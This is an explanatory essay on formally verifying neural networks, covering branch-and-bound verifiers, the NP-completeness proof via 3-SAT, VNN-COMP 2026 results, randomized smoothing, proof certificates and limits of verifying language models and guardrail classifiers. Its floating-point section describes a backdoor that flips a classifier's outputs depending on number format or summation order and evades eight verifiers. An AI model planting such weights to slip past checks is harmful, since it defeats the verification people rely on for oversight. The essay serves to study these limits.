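In a deep network, a split usually concerns a hidden unit, so the condition that the unit's input z is at most 0 doesn't correspond to a smaller box of network inputs. β-CROWN, a part of α,β-CROWN, handles this by adding a term −βz, with β ≥ 0, to the quantity it maximises. Wherever z ≤ 0, this term can't lower the total, so the new maximum over the whole box is still a sound upper limit for the case. For example, if x ranges from −1 to 1, its maximum is 1. If a split requires x ≤ 0, setting β = 1 turns x into x − x, and the limit drops to 0. The verifier tunes β together with the slopes. It doesn't need to solve a separate linear program for each case,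 so a graphics processor can bound thousands of cases in parallel.

Verifiers can also skip cases that can't occur. In the example, q can't be on while p is off. The verifier NeuralSAT records such impossible combinations and skips every later case that contains one. α,β-CROWN uses similar facts to add constraints, known as cutting planes, that tighten its bounds.

These arguments assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Katz and colleagues checked Reluplex for accumulated rounding errors and reset its equations when the error grew too large, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. Earlier editions of the competition accepted a counterexample even if it violated the specification only within a small numerical tolerance, so in principle one verifier could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Ladner and colleagues explain that in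 2026 an input counted as evidence against another verifier's proof only if it violated the exact specification when the organisers ran the network, and even that result is for one version of the software on one type of machine.

### Why the cost grows

Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so 40 of them can produce about a trillion. The number of undecided ReLUs depends on both the network and the region of inputs. Most ReLUs usually keep the same state over a small region, but a wider region leaves more of them undecided. This is one reason researchers often verify local robustness, where the region is small by definition.

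A better algorithm might seem likely to remove the doubling, but there is strong evidence that no algorithm can do so for every network. It comes from a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula has variables that are each true or false, and a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions. An example from Bollig is

$$(X_1 \lor X_2 \lor X_3) \land (\lnot X_1 \lor X_2 \lor \lnot X_3) \land (\lnot X_2 \lor X_3 \lor X_4)$$

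The puzzle is to find values that satisfy every clause. Making X₂ and X₃ true solves this one.

Bollig shows how to turn any such formula into a network with one hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each clause gets one ReLU. For a clause whose three conditions have the values r₁, r₂ and r₃, where a negated variable contributes 1 − x, the network computes

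$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - r_1 - r_2 - r_3)$$

This is 1 if at least one condition holds and 0 if none does. The network adds up these values, so with c clauses the total is c exactly when every clause is satisfied. The inputs could also be fractions, so each variable gets two more ReLUs:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x) - 0.5$$

This expression is zero only when x is 0 or 1. A formula with v variables and c clauses therefore needs c + 2v hidden units, or 11 for the example.

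Suppose the specification is that no input makes the total equal c while all the variable checks equal zero. A counterexample is exactly a solution to the puzzle, so a fast complete verifier would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be reduced to it, so a fast solver for 3-SAT would solve them all quickly.

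Finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is in NP because, given a list of which ReLUs are on, a computer can use linear programming to check quickly whether that combination contains a violation. Since the problem is also NP-hard, it is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues published the first proof, but it had flaws. One part of their construction, meant to keep every input close to 0 or 1, also allows 0.5. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). They later showed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) that the problem remains hard even if the weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number.

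Proving that a property has no counterexample is a problem in coNP, the counterpart of NP. A counterexample is short and easy to check, but a proof that none exists may have to cover a huge number of cases. Most researchers believe that NP and coNP are different. If they are, no proof system that a computer can check quickly has reasonably short proofs for all the true properties of ReLU networks. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that a powerful AI will find proofs that people can't, but some true properties would have no short proof for it to find.

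These results concern the worst networks, and training doesn't aim to produce networks that encode logic puzzles. Perhaps the hard cases depend on precisely tuned weights, and a little randomness would make them easy. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) tests this idea mathematically by adding random noise of about 0.0005 to every weight and bias. The proof uses formulas that are either satisfiable or so contradictory that any choice of values breaks at least a tenth of the clauses, and telling these two kinds apart is also NP-hard. For a formula with 3,000 clauses, the network's largest output is 1,000 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 900 if not, and the noise is very unlikely to close this gap. So, unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem in NP, no sound and complete verifier is fast on average for every network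 with noise added. Soltanalian stresses that this doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and the Reluplex experiments suggest that many real cases are much easier than the worst ones.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness doesn't determine how many steps a problem takes. To estimate that, researchers long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^{δn} steps on some formulas with n variables, for some fixed δ above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. If the exponent were √n, for example, a formula with 10,000 variables would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

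The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis removes the support for some claims about verification. One simple way to verify a network is to list every region of inputs on which it is linear. With d inputs and ℓ layers of at most n units, this takes roughly n^{(ℓ−1)d} steps. For the collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, that is about 10⁵¹ steps, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ but still far too many to carry out. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that no method could do substantially better in the worst case if the hypothesis held. Because it doesn't hold, a substantially better method may exist, although the refutation doesn't provide one.

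Verification is still NP-complete, because that result doesn't depend on the hypothesis. A running time such as 2^{√n} eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, so the new algorithms don't show that computers can solve 3-SAT quickly. Whether any algorithm can do so is the P versus NP question, which is still open. The practical effect is even smaller. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every formula that fits in a computer's memory.

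### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also make the network easier to verify. The function in the worked example has another form:

$$g(x) = 0.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(0.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)\big)$$

The functions f and g are equal for every input x. Interval arithmetic proves only that f ≤ 1, but it immediately proves that g ≤ 0.5, because the output of g's outer ReLU can't be negative. How hard a property is to prove therefore depends on the network's weights as well as on the function they compute.

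Certified training looks for weights that make proofs easy. The training program computes bounds over a small region around each example and reduces the largest error those bounds allow, rather than the error on the example alone. For a classifier, it tries to keep the lowest possible score of the correct label above the highest possible scores of the others. When it succeeds, the same easily computed bounds prove local robustness without splitting. Interval bounds are loose, but they are popular for this purpose because they only about double the arithmetic and training can adapt the weights to them.

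Certified training tends to produce networks that make more mistakes on ordinary inputs than networks trained for accuracy alone. The bounds don't distinguish a real weakness in the network from looseness in the calculation, so training penalises both and discards weights that would have classified well. Perfect bounds wouldn't remove this problem entirely. If two examples with different correct labels are less than 2r apart, no classifier can label both correctly and keep each answer the same out to a distance r, because the two regions overlap. Developers also have to use certified training while building the network, so it doesn't help someone who wants a proof about an existing model.

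### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's weights. It builds a new classifier that makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on every noisy copy and returns the most common label. The noise in each coordinate follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

If an attacker shifts the original input slightly, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it and mostly overlaps the old cloud, so the share of copies with a given label can't change much. If a label has probability P before a shift of length r, then its probability afterwards is at least

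$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(P) - r/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t. For example, if 97.7% of noisy copies of a picture get the label "stop sign", a shift of length σ leaves at least 84%. The label keeps its majority for every shift shorter than σΦ⁻¹(P), which here is 2σ. This holds for any network, however large or obscure.

The probability P has to be estimated by sampling, so the guarantee is statistical. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that P is at least 99.7%, which guarantees the label out to a distance of about 2.75σ. With 100,000 copies, the distance grows only to about 4σ. Unlike the trials in many ordinary tests, these samples are independent, because the program draws the noise itself. The formula also covers every shift within that distance, including the worst one an attacker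 could choose.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network, and each certified answer may take thousands of runs. More noise increases the guaranteed distance but makes the picture harder to recognise. The distances are also small for large images. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.5, a guaranteed distance of 4σ, or 2, covers changing one pixel completely or changing every brightness value by about 0.005. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels can shift the picture by up to about 35, far outside the guarantee.

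## What had verifiers proved about real networks by 2026?

The best public record of what verifiers can do comes from the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), whose organisers run all the tools on the same questions. The July 2026 contest had 13 tools and 24 sets of questions in its main track. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools and 16 sets for the year before.

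Each question, called an instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The tool can answer that the network meets the specification, or that it doesn't, in which case the tool must supply a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues explain that the tools ran on rented computers of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points, no answer earned zero, and a wrong answer lost 150, so guessing improves a tool's expected score only if the guess has more than about a 94% chance of being right.

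The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 instances. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182, so in more than a third of the instances it settled, the network violated the specification. The second-place tool, vibecheck, settled 3,108 instances with no wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It mostly combines known methods, such as linear bounds, zonotopes and branch and bound.

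α,β-CROWN's success rate of 94% doesn't mean that verifiers can settle 94% of the questions people might ask about neural networks. The participants vote on which sets enter the main track, and the people who propose the sets choose networks and properties that a tool has some hope of handling in minutes. A single set about classifying sentences supplies almost a third of the instances, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them. Without that set, its rate is 91%. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample and then computes linear bounds without splitting, settled 46% of the main track.

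### Network size and difficulty

The collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex are still used in the contest, where they are called ACAS Xu. Their five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft. Reluplex needed hours per network for one property, but in 2026 three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

The other networks vary enormously in their number of parameters, which are the weights and biases together. These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of them, from the figures of Ladner and colleagues:

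| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a small drone | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
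| Two-level lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifiers have a perfect record on the largest network and their worst record on the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. These transformers apply the architecture of language models to pictures and have only two or three layers. Their results are worse partly because the proposers of the transformer set removed every picture for which a search found a counterexample or basic linear bounds gave a proof, leaving only hard cases.

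The size of the input region also matters, because a wider region leaves more ReLUs undecided. If the region is a single input, running the network once settles the question, however many parameters it has. Some of the VGGNet16 questions allow changes to only one pixel. The lattice networks have millions of parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the whole region into small squares until its bounds are tight enough. This is impossible with 3,072 inputs, because cutting each range in half once produces 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

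Some properties are hard to verify even for a tiny network. The drone set tests whether a controller always brings the drone back towards a stable state, and its network has 275 parameters. Only α,β-CROWN and vibecheck settled more than nine of the 80 instances. Memory use also depends on more than the parameter count. In the experiments of *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, the main use of memory during branch and bound was storing the adjustable slopes for each ReLU, not the network's weights.

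### How close are the properties to rules of conduct?

By a rough count, two-thirds of the main track's instances are about local robustness, and each covers a tiny region of the possible inputs. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, consists of 3,072 brightness values. If each value may change by up to 2/255 in either direction, a proof covers at most one part in 10⁵⁵⁴³ of the possible pictures. Nearly all the pictures outside that region are meaningless noise, but they also include every other photograph, even a second one of the same object.

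The sentence classifiers seem more relevant to an AI assistant. One is meant to recognise when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other to recognise medical questions that a chatbot could answer dangerously. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. Each box is the smallest one that contains the lists for several rewordings of a sentence, all meant to preserve its meaning. The specification is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. This holds for 418 boxes and fails for 662. Some of the failures may matter little, because a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence. The proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model that supplies its inputs, and other rewordings could fall outside the box.

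The ACAS Xu properties come closer to rules of conduct. One, described by Katz and colleagues, is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. This covers a whole range of situations, and engineers can state it because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. But it applies to one piece of advice at a time and doesn't establish that two aircraft following the advice will miss each other. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in their report on a companion contest, ARCH-COMP. VNN-COMP mostly examines networks alone, while ARCH-COMP examines how a machine controlled by a network behaves over time.

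A few VNN-COMP benchmarks do include a mathematical description of the surroundings. One, cersyve, combines a controller with equations for the machine's motion. The verifier has to determine whether the machine, once in a region that its designers consider safe, always stays there. A proof has to cover every state within the stated limits. α,β-CROWN proved this for six of the 12 instances and refuted it for the other six. These networks have at most six inputs and a few thousand parameters. By 2026 verifiers had proved real rules of conduct, but only for small controllers whose surroundings can be described by a few equations.

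The 2026 contest also introduced a specification format that can express comparisons between two runs of the same network, which the old format couldn't. Fairness and the noninterference rule for the email assistant both require such comparisons. Two sets of instances use only the new format, and both concern ACAS Xu networks. α,β-CROWN settled all 100 instances in these sets, 54 of them by finding counterexamples.

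### Certified accuracy

Researchers often report an image classifier's certified accuracy, which is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six networks built with certified training. On CIFAR-10, one network labels 83.54% of the pictures correctly, and its certified accuracy is 66.04% for changes of up to 2/255 per brightness value. A similar network has 57.19% ordinary accuracy and 35.49% certified accuracy for changes of up to 8/255. Networks trained only for accuracy label more than 99% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

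The 17.5-point gap at 2/255 has two causes. For 6.58% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN ran out of time after 1,000 seconds. For another 10.9%, it found a nearly identical picture that the network labels differently. Across all six networks, it ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 pictures. Those attempts, which produced no answer, would take about 35 days if run one after another.

The timeouts can also make a better network look worse. A wider version of the first network has higher ordinary accuracy, at 85.37%, but lower certified accuracy, at 60.28%. The verifier timed out on 14.33% of its pictures. If the wider network is robust on all of those, its true robust accuracy is 74.61%, compared with at most 72.62% for the narrower one. Nobody knows which network is more robust, so a developer who chooses the one with the higher certified accuracy may only be choosing the one that is easier to verify.

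### Wrong answers

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it, and eight of the 13 tools gave answers that were counted as wrong in the main track. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 wrong answers, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. These figures overstate the number of false proofs because they include correct reports of violations where the counterexample was missing or invalid. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug of this kind.

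In another respect the figures are too low, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. They accept a claim that a property holds unless another tool presents a valid counterexample, so a false proof that nobody refutes earns full points. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches around the most promising ones, and can report that a property holds when it has found no violation. Its developer says these answers are unsound, but the organisers accepted 204 of them, and SobolBox got full marks on two sets, including the lattice networks. ACT, which finished tenth, reported that all 200 of the vision transformer properties hold, 77 more than α,β-CROWN could prove. ACT may be right, but its errors elsewhere are a reason for doubt, and the proposers of the vision transformer set warn that the set is poorly suited to exposing unsound verifiers.

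Two other benchmark sets are better at exposing verifiers' errors. One consists of 100 logic puzzles turned into networks, much like the networks in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Its builder knew in advance that half of the puzzles have solutions. α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT and a tool called Bright answered all 100 correctly. The other set, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples placed where the usual searches tend to miss them. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on the set's 60 instances. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the set, gave one, which was its only error in the main track.

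One known error in more than 3,000 answers is a good record for ordinary engineering, but it is less reassuring if someone builds a network to exploit the verifier's errors.

### Real numbers and computer numbers

Even a verifier without bugs can certify a network that misbehaves in use, because computers round. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so

$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0, \qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1$$

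In exact arithmetic both are 1. A network adds thousands of terms, and the order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs the computer handles at once.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this difference into a backdoor. They gave a classifier of handwritten digits extra units that compute sums like the ones above. The result depends on the number format or order of addition the machine uses, and one possible result makes the network give wrong labels. One version labelled 98.11% of the test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another scored 0.11% when a graphics processor handled one picture at a time and 98.11% when it handled ten together.

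Szász and colleagues then tried eight verifiers on these networks, including earlier versions of the methods in α,β-CROWN. All eight missed the backdoor that depends on the number format and the hardest of the three that depend on the order of addition. The verifiers weren't making arithmetic mistakes. Most of them carefully allow for rounding in their own calculations, but they bound the network as it would run in exact arithmetic, where it behaves well.

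This attack requires someone to plant unusual weights, and it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces them. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the outputs very slightly and matters only when two labels are almost tied. But the kind of intelligent opponent that Tegmark and Omohundro worry about could plant such weights.

A developer can close this gap by fixing the hardware, the number format and the exact order of every operation, and then having the verifier follow the same order. Szász and colleagues expect sound verification to take an impractical amount of computation without strong assumptions of this kind. A verifier can also check the program that runs the network instead of the mathematical formula. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) studies tools that can reason about rounding and other details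 of the code.

### Proofs that other programs can check

People can rely less on the verifier by having it output its proof as a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

The network from the previous section, f = p − q with p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 0.5), has a very short one. Suppose the claim is that f never reaches 0.6. The certificate splits the problem according to whether p is on, and for each case it lists inequalities that add up to something impossible. If p is off, then −q ≥ 0.6, and adding q ≥ 0 gives 0 ≥ 0.6. If p is on, then p equals x, and

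$$(x - q \ge 0.6) \;+\; (q - x \ge -0.5) \quad\text{gives}\quad 0 \ge 0.1$$

In larger problems, the certificate also includes the number to multiply each inequality by before adding. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, suitable multipliers always exist. Finding them may take the verifier a long time, but the checker only has to multiply and add. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time for one check grows in proportion to the length of the inequalities and multipliers. The checker can use exact fractions, so rounding errors in the verifier don't matter.

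The difficulty is the number of cases a verifier must check. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that the certificates of the verifier Marabou grow with the number of case splits, which can be exponential in the number of ReLUs, so even small networks may need a great deal of memory. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens certificates by deleting unnecessary steps, but the worst case is still exponential.

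The checker also has to be reliable. Marabou's built-in checker uses rounded arithmetic, so researchers wrote another in Imandra, a language suited to exact calculation and to proofs about programs (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025). *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes proving a whole verifier reliable as close to infeasible, because mature verifiers are so large and complicated. *TorchLean* (2026) also uses a separate checker, in Lean, a proof checker popular with mathematicians. It treats outside verifiers as untrusted and checks the bounds they export with a small program.

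In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) count only a handful of verifiers that can produce certificates, each in its own format. Their tool uses a standard format that an independent program can check, and its certificates are valid in the vast majority of cases. VNN-COMP did not require certificates in 2026, though Ladner and colleagues name requiring them as a long-term goal. Anyone who relies on the contest's proofs therefore has to trust the verifiers, including one written largely by an AI. Tegmark and Omohundro propose an arrangement in which people would have to trust only a small checker.

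Certificates don't solve the rounding problem either. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* acknowledges that current verifiers assume an ideal mathematical version of the network. A digit classifier with Szász and colleagues' 32-bit trigger could therefore have a valid certificate and still mislabel almost every digit on a 32-bit machine.

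## What can be proved about a language model?

A proof that the email assistant's network never discloses a record would be a proof about a language model. This is a network that reads a text and gives a probability to each word-piece, or token, that could come next. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and a prompt is 1,000 tokens long, which is a page or two of text. The number of possible prompts is

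$$100{,}000^{1{,}000} = 10^{5000}$$

Nearly all possible inputs to a language model are gibberish, but a proof can't simply leave those out, because attackers have found strings of apparent gibberish that make models misbehave.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only send prompts and read the replies must, in the worst case, try every prompt. If it skips one, it can't distinguish the model from another that gives the same replies to all the other prompts but breaks the rule on the skipped one. A sound verifier therefore can't certify either model.

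This limit doesn't apply to verifiers that use bound propagation, because they read the weights. But language models are harder to bound than image classifiers for several reasons.

### Why text is harder than pictures

Local robustness makes sense for pictures because a slight change to every brightness value leaves the picture looking the same. Text has no changes that small. Replacing one letter can turn "do not send the record" into "do now send the record". A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a verifier can draw a small box around those numbers. But the box usually contains no other token's embedding, and so no other text.

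A more meaningful set allows synonyms. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five possible replacements, the set contains 6²⁰ sentences, or about 4 × 10¹⁵. Researchers have certified small text classifiers over such sets. But someone has to choose the synonyms, and the set excludes rewordings that change the word order.

The architecture causes trouble too. Nearly all language models are transformers, which use a step called attention to combine information from different tokens. The network gives each earlier token j a score sⱼ and converts the scores into shares with a function called softmax:

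$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_r e^{s_r}}$$

Each score comes from multiplying numbers that all depend on the input, and simple methods give bounds that are too wide for such products. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, then x times x lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives −1 to 1.

Setting separate limits on each softmax share causes a similar problem, because it ignores the fact that the shares must add up to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tokens whose shares lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. The three lower limits add up to 1, so the shares must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token always has the largest share. Taken separately, though, the limits would allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5.

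*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) solves one part of this problem exactly. Given limits on the scores, it finds the smallest possible value of any weighted sum of the shares. Raising one score while the others stay fixed either only raises or only lowers such a sum, so the minimum occurs where every score is at one of its limits. For example, with two tokens and scores between 0 and 1, the second token's share is smallest, at about 27%, when its score is 0 and the other is 1. No sound method that uses only the limits can give a better bound. However, the limits leave out how the scores are related, since they all depend on the same text.

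A language model also writes its reply one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next run, so a proof about the next token doesn't cover the whole reply. The model's final probabilities come from softmax too, which never outputs zero in exact arithmetic. If the model samples from all its tokens, every possible reply to every prompt therefore has some chance of appearing, and the statement "this model never outputs a customer's record" is false. Developers can avoid this by discarding unlikely tokens or always choosing the most likely one. Otherwise, the specification has to limit the probability of such an output instead of forbidding it.

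Then there is size. The largest open-weight language models have around a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as the VGGNet16 image classifier.

### Guardrail classifiers

The problem is smaller if we prove something about a filter instead of the model that writes the text. One such filter, a guardrail classifier, reads prompts or replies and flags harmful ones. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three guardrail classifiers to detect toxic language, built from two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, and from Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. In each classifier, the transformer condenses the text into a list of numbers x. A final step, the classification head, then computes a score w·x + b and flags the text if the score is above a threshold.

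The proofs concern only the head. To specify what counts as toxic, Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic texts through the transformer and drew a box around the resulting lists, after rotating the axes for a closer fit. If the box runs from lᵢ to uᵢ in each direction, the lowest score anywhere in it is

$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\ w_i u_i) + b$$

If this is above the threshold, the head flags every point in the box. The answer is exact, and computing it takes one pass through the weights.

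None of the classifiers passed. Kezins and colleagues also tried grouping the toxic texts into clusters, with a smaller box around each, and using a more cautious threshold, but they still found counterexamples in every configuration.

As with the sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP, a counterexample may not correspond to any real text. Suppose two toxic texts produce the points (1, 3) and (3, 1), and the head computes x₁ + x₂ − 3 and flags anything above zero. It flags both texts, which each score 1. But the smallest box around the two points also contains (1, 1), which scores −1 and so is a counterexample, though perhaps no text produces it. Kezins and colleagues can't convert their counterexamples back into text, so they can't tell from the proofs which counterexamples an attacker could use.

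Even a successful proof would have covered only some toxic texts and a small part of the model. In a preliminary check, the researchers drew the boxes from 9,900 of the toxic texts and tested them on 100 others. The Llama classifier's single box contained only 23% of the new toxic texts, so a proof about that box would not have covered the other 77%. The proof also takes the transformer's output as given and applies only to the classifier's head, which has about 4,100 parameters, or one in every two million in the model.

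Kezins and colleagues also calculated a probabilistic guarantee. They fitted a combination of bell curves to the toxic points and computed the chance that a point drawn from those curves scores above the threshold. They report a chance of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT at the threshold that best balanced missed toxic texts against false alarms. BERT reached 100% only with a threshold low enough to catch every toxic text in the evaluation set. The calculation is exact for the fitted curves, but real toxic texts may not follow them, and an attacker has no reason to choose texts that do.

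### Translating the model into an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, a kind of machine that verification tools already handle well. It has a finite number of states, reads a text one token at a time, and combines the weights of the steps it could take. Computer scientists have long had algorithms for comparing such machines and proving properties of them.

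The translation starts from a transformer with a single layer. Its attention step outputs a weighted average of vectors vⱼ, one for each token:

$$h = \frac{\sum_j v_j\, e^{s_j}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A machine can compute this in one pass through the text by keeping two running totals, one for the top of the fraction and one for the bottom. Agarwal and colleagues present this as an exact equivalence. Their formulas mistakenly divide by the bottom total twice, but this is easy to fix. The scores also depend on the last token of the text, so a machine that doesn't know that token in advance needs separate totals for each possible last token.

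The totals can take infinitely many values, but an automaton has finitely many states, so the next step is an approximation. It uses a table of the model's outputs for every possible beginning of a text combined with every possible ending, each up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a length of only two, there are about 10¹⁰ beginnings and 10¹⁰ endings, so the table has about 10²⁰ entries. The full procedure is therefore impractical for real vocabularies. Where it works, a proof about the automaton holds for the transformer only on short texts, and only as far as the approximation is accurate.

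Agarwal and colleagues also describe a statistical test of whether a model's outputs follow nearly the same distribution as an automaton's. The test needs only samples, so it could be used on models whose weights are secret. But a model that passes could still fail on rare occasions. The test measures the distance between the two distributions by adding up the differences in probability over all texts. If the total is 0.01, up to 0.5% of the model's outputs could be texts that the automaton never produces. For an email assistant that handles 10,000 messages a day, this could mean 50 leaks a day, even if someone had proved that the automaton never leaks.

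### The probability of a harmful reply

Sampling gives every reply some chance of appearing, so a more natural goal is to limit the chance of a harmful one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) does this for one prompt at a time. A separate judge, such as a trained classifier or a human moderator, decides what counts as harmful, and the guarantee doesn't cover the judge's mistakes. Once the judge flags the beginning of a reply, every continuation also counts as harmful.

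The possible replies form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of a path is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose a search finds a three-token opening that the judge flags, and the tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5. The chance of a harmful reply is then at least 0.001. If the search finds a separate harmful branch with probability 0.0004, the lower bound rises to 0.0014. These bounds have no statistical uncertainty.

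To find harmful branches quickly, Nazeri and colleagues compare the model's internal activity on examples of harmful and harmless replies, and use the difference to steer the search. The bound stays valid even if the steering works badly, because the probabilities come from the original model. The search can also establish the probability of very rare events. It would take about a billion samples, on average, to see a reply with a one-in-a-billion chance, but once the search has found it, calculating its probability takes only one run of the model per token.

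A lower bound can prove that a model is dangerous, but someone who wants to show that it is safe needs an upper bound. Here Nazeri and colleagues fall back on statistics, using the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is closely related to the rule of three. If none of n sampled replies is harmful, then with 99% confidence

$$p \le 1 - 0.005^{1/n} \approx \frac{5.3}{n}$$

A thousand harmless replies support a limit of about 0.5% on the chance of a harmful one, but only for the settings used in the test. In one example, the model produced no harmful replies at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0, where it chooses unlikely tokens more often.

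Exact upper bounds are possible when a model has few plausible replies. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) studies a GPT-2-type model that reads a description of a part and writes a plan for making it, as a sequence of manufacturing operations. For each description, the method builds a Markov chain, a set of states linked by known probabilities, that represents some of the plans the model could write. A standard tool then checks the chain against rules for valid plans. The plans left out of the chain might also break a rule, so their total probability is the uncertainty in the result. For example, if the chain covered 97% of the probability, and plans with a total probability of 2% broke a rule, the true chance of a violation would be between 2% and 5%. This is a sound guarantee about the output of the whole model, but only for one input at a time.

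The same approach would be much less useful for ordinary writing, where probability is spread over a huge number of replies. Even if a model's most likely token had a 90% chance at each of 100 steps, its most likely reply would have a probability of about 0.003%. Covering 97% of the probability would take at least 36,000 replies, and in practice far more, because every other reply is less likely.

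### Average failure rates and attackers

Other researchers estimate how often a model fails on prompts drawn from a dataset. Even a rigorous bound on that rate would be a bound on an average, and an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. Let D(x) be the fraction of ordinary prompts that are exactly x, and let p(x) be the chance of a harmful reply to x. If the average failure rate is at most r, then all that follows for a single prompt is

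$$p(x) \le \frac{r}{D(x)}$$

Suppose r is one in a million. If a greeting makes up a tenth of the prompts in ordinary use, the model can fail on it at most once in 100,000 times. But the model could, without breaking the bound, fail every time on a prompt that makes up less than a millionth of ordinary use. Almost all of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts are that rare, and the attacker can choose any of them.

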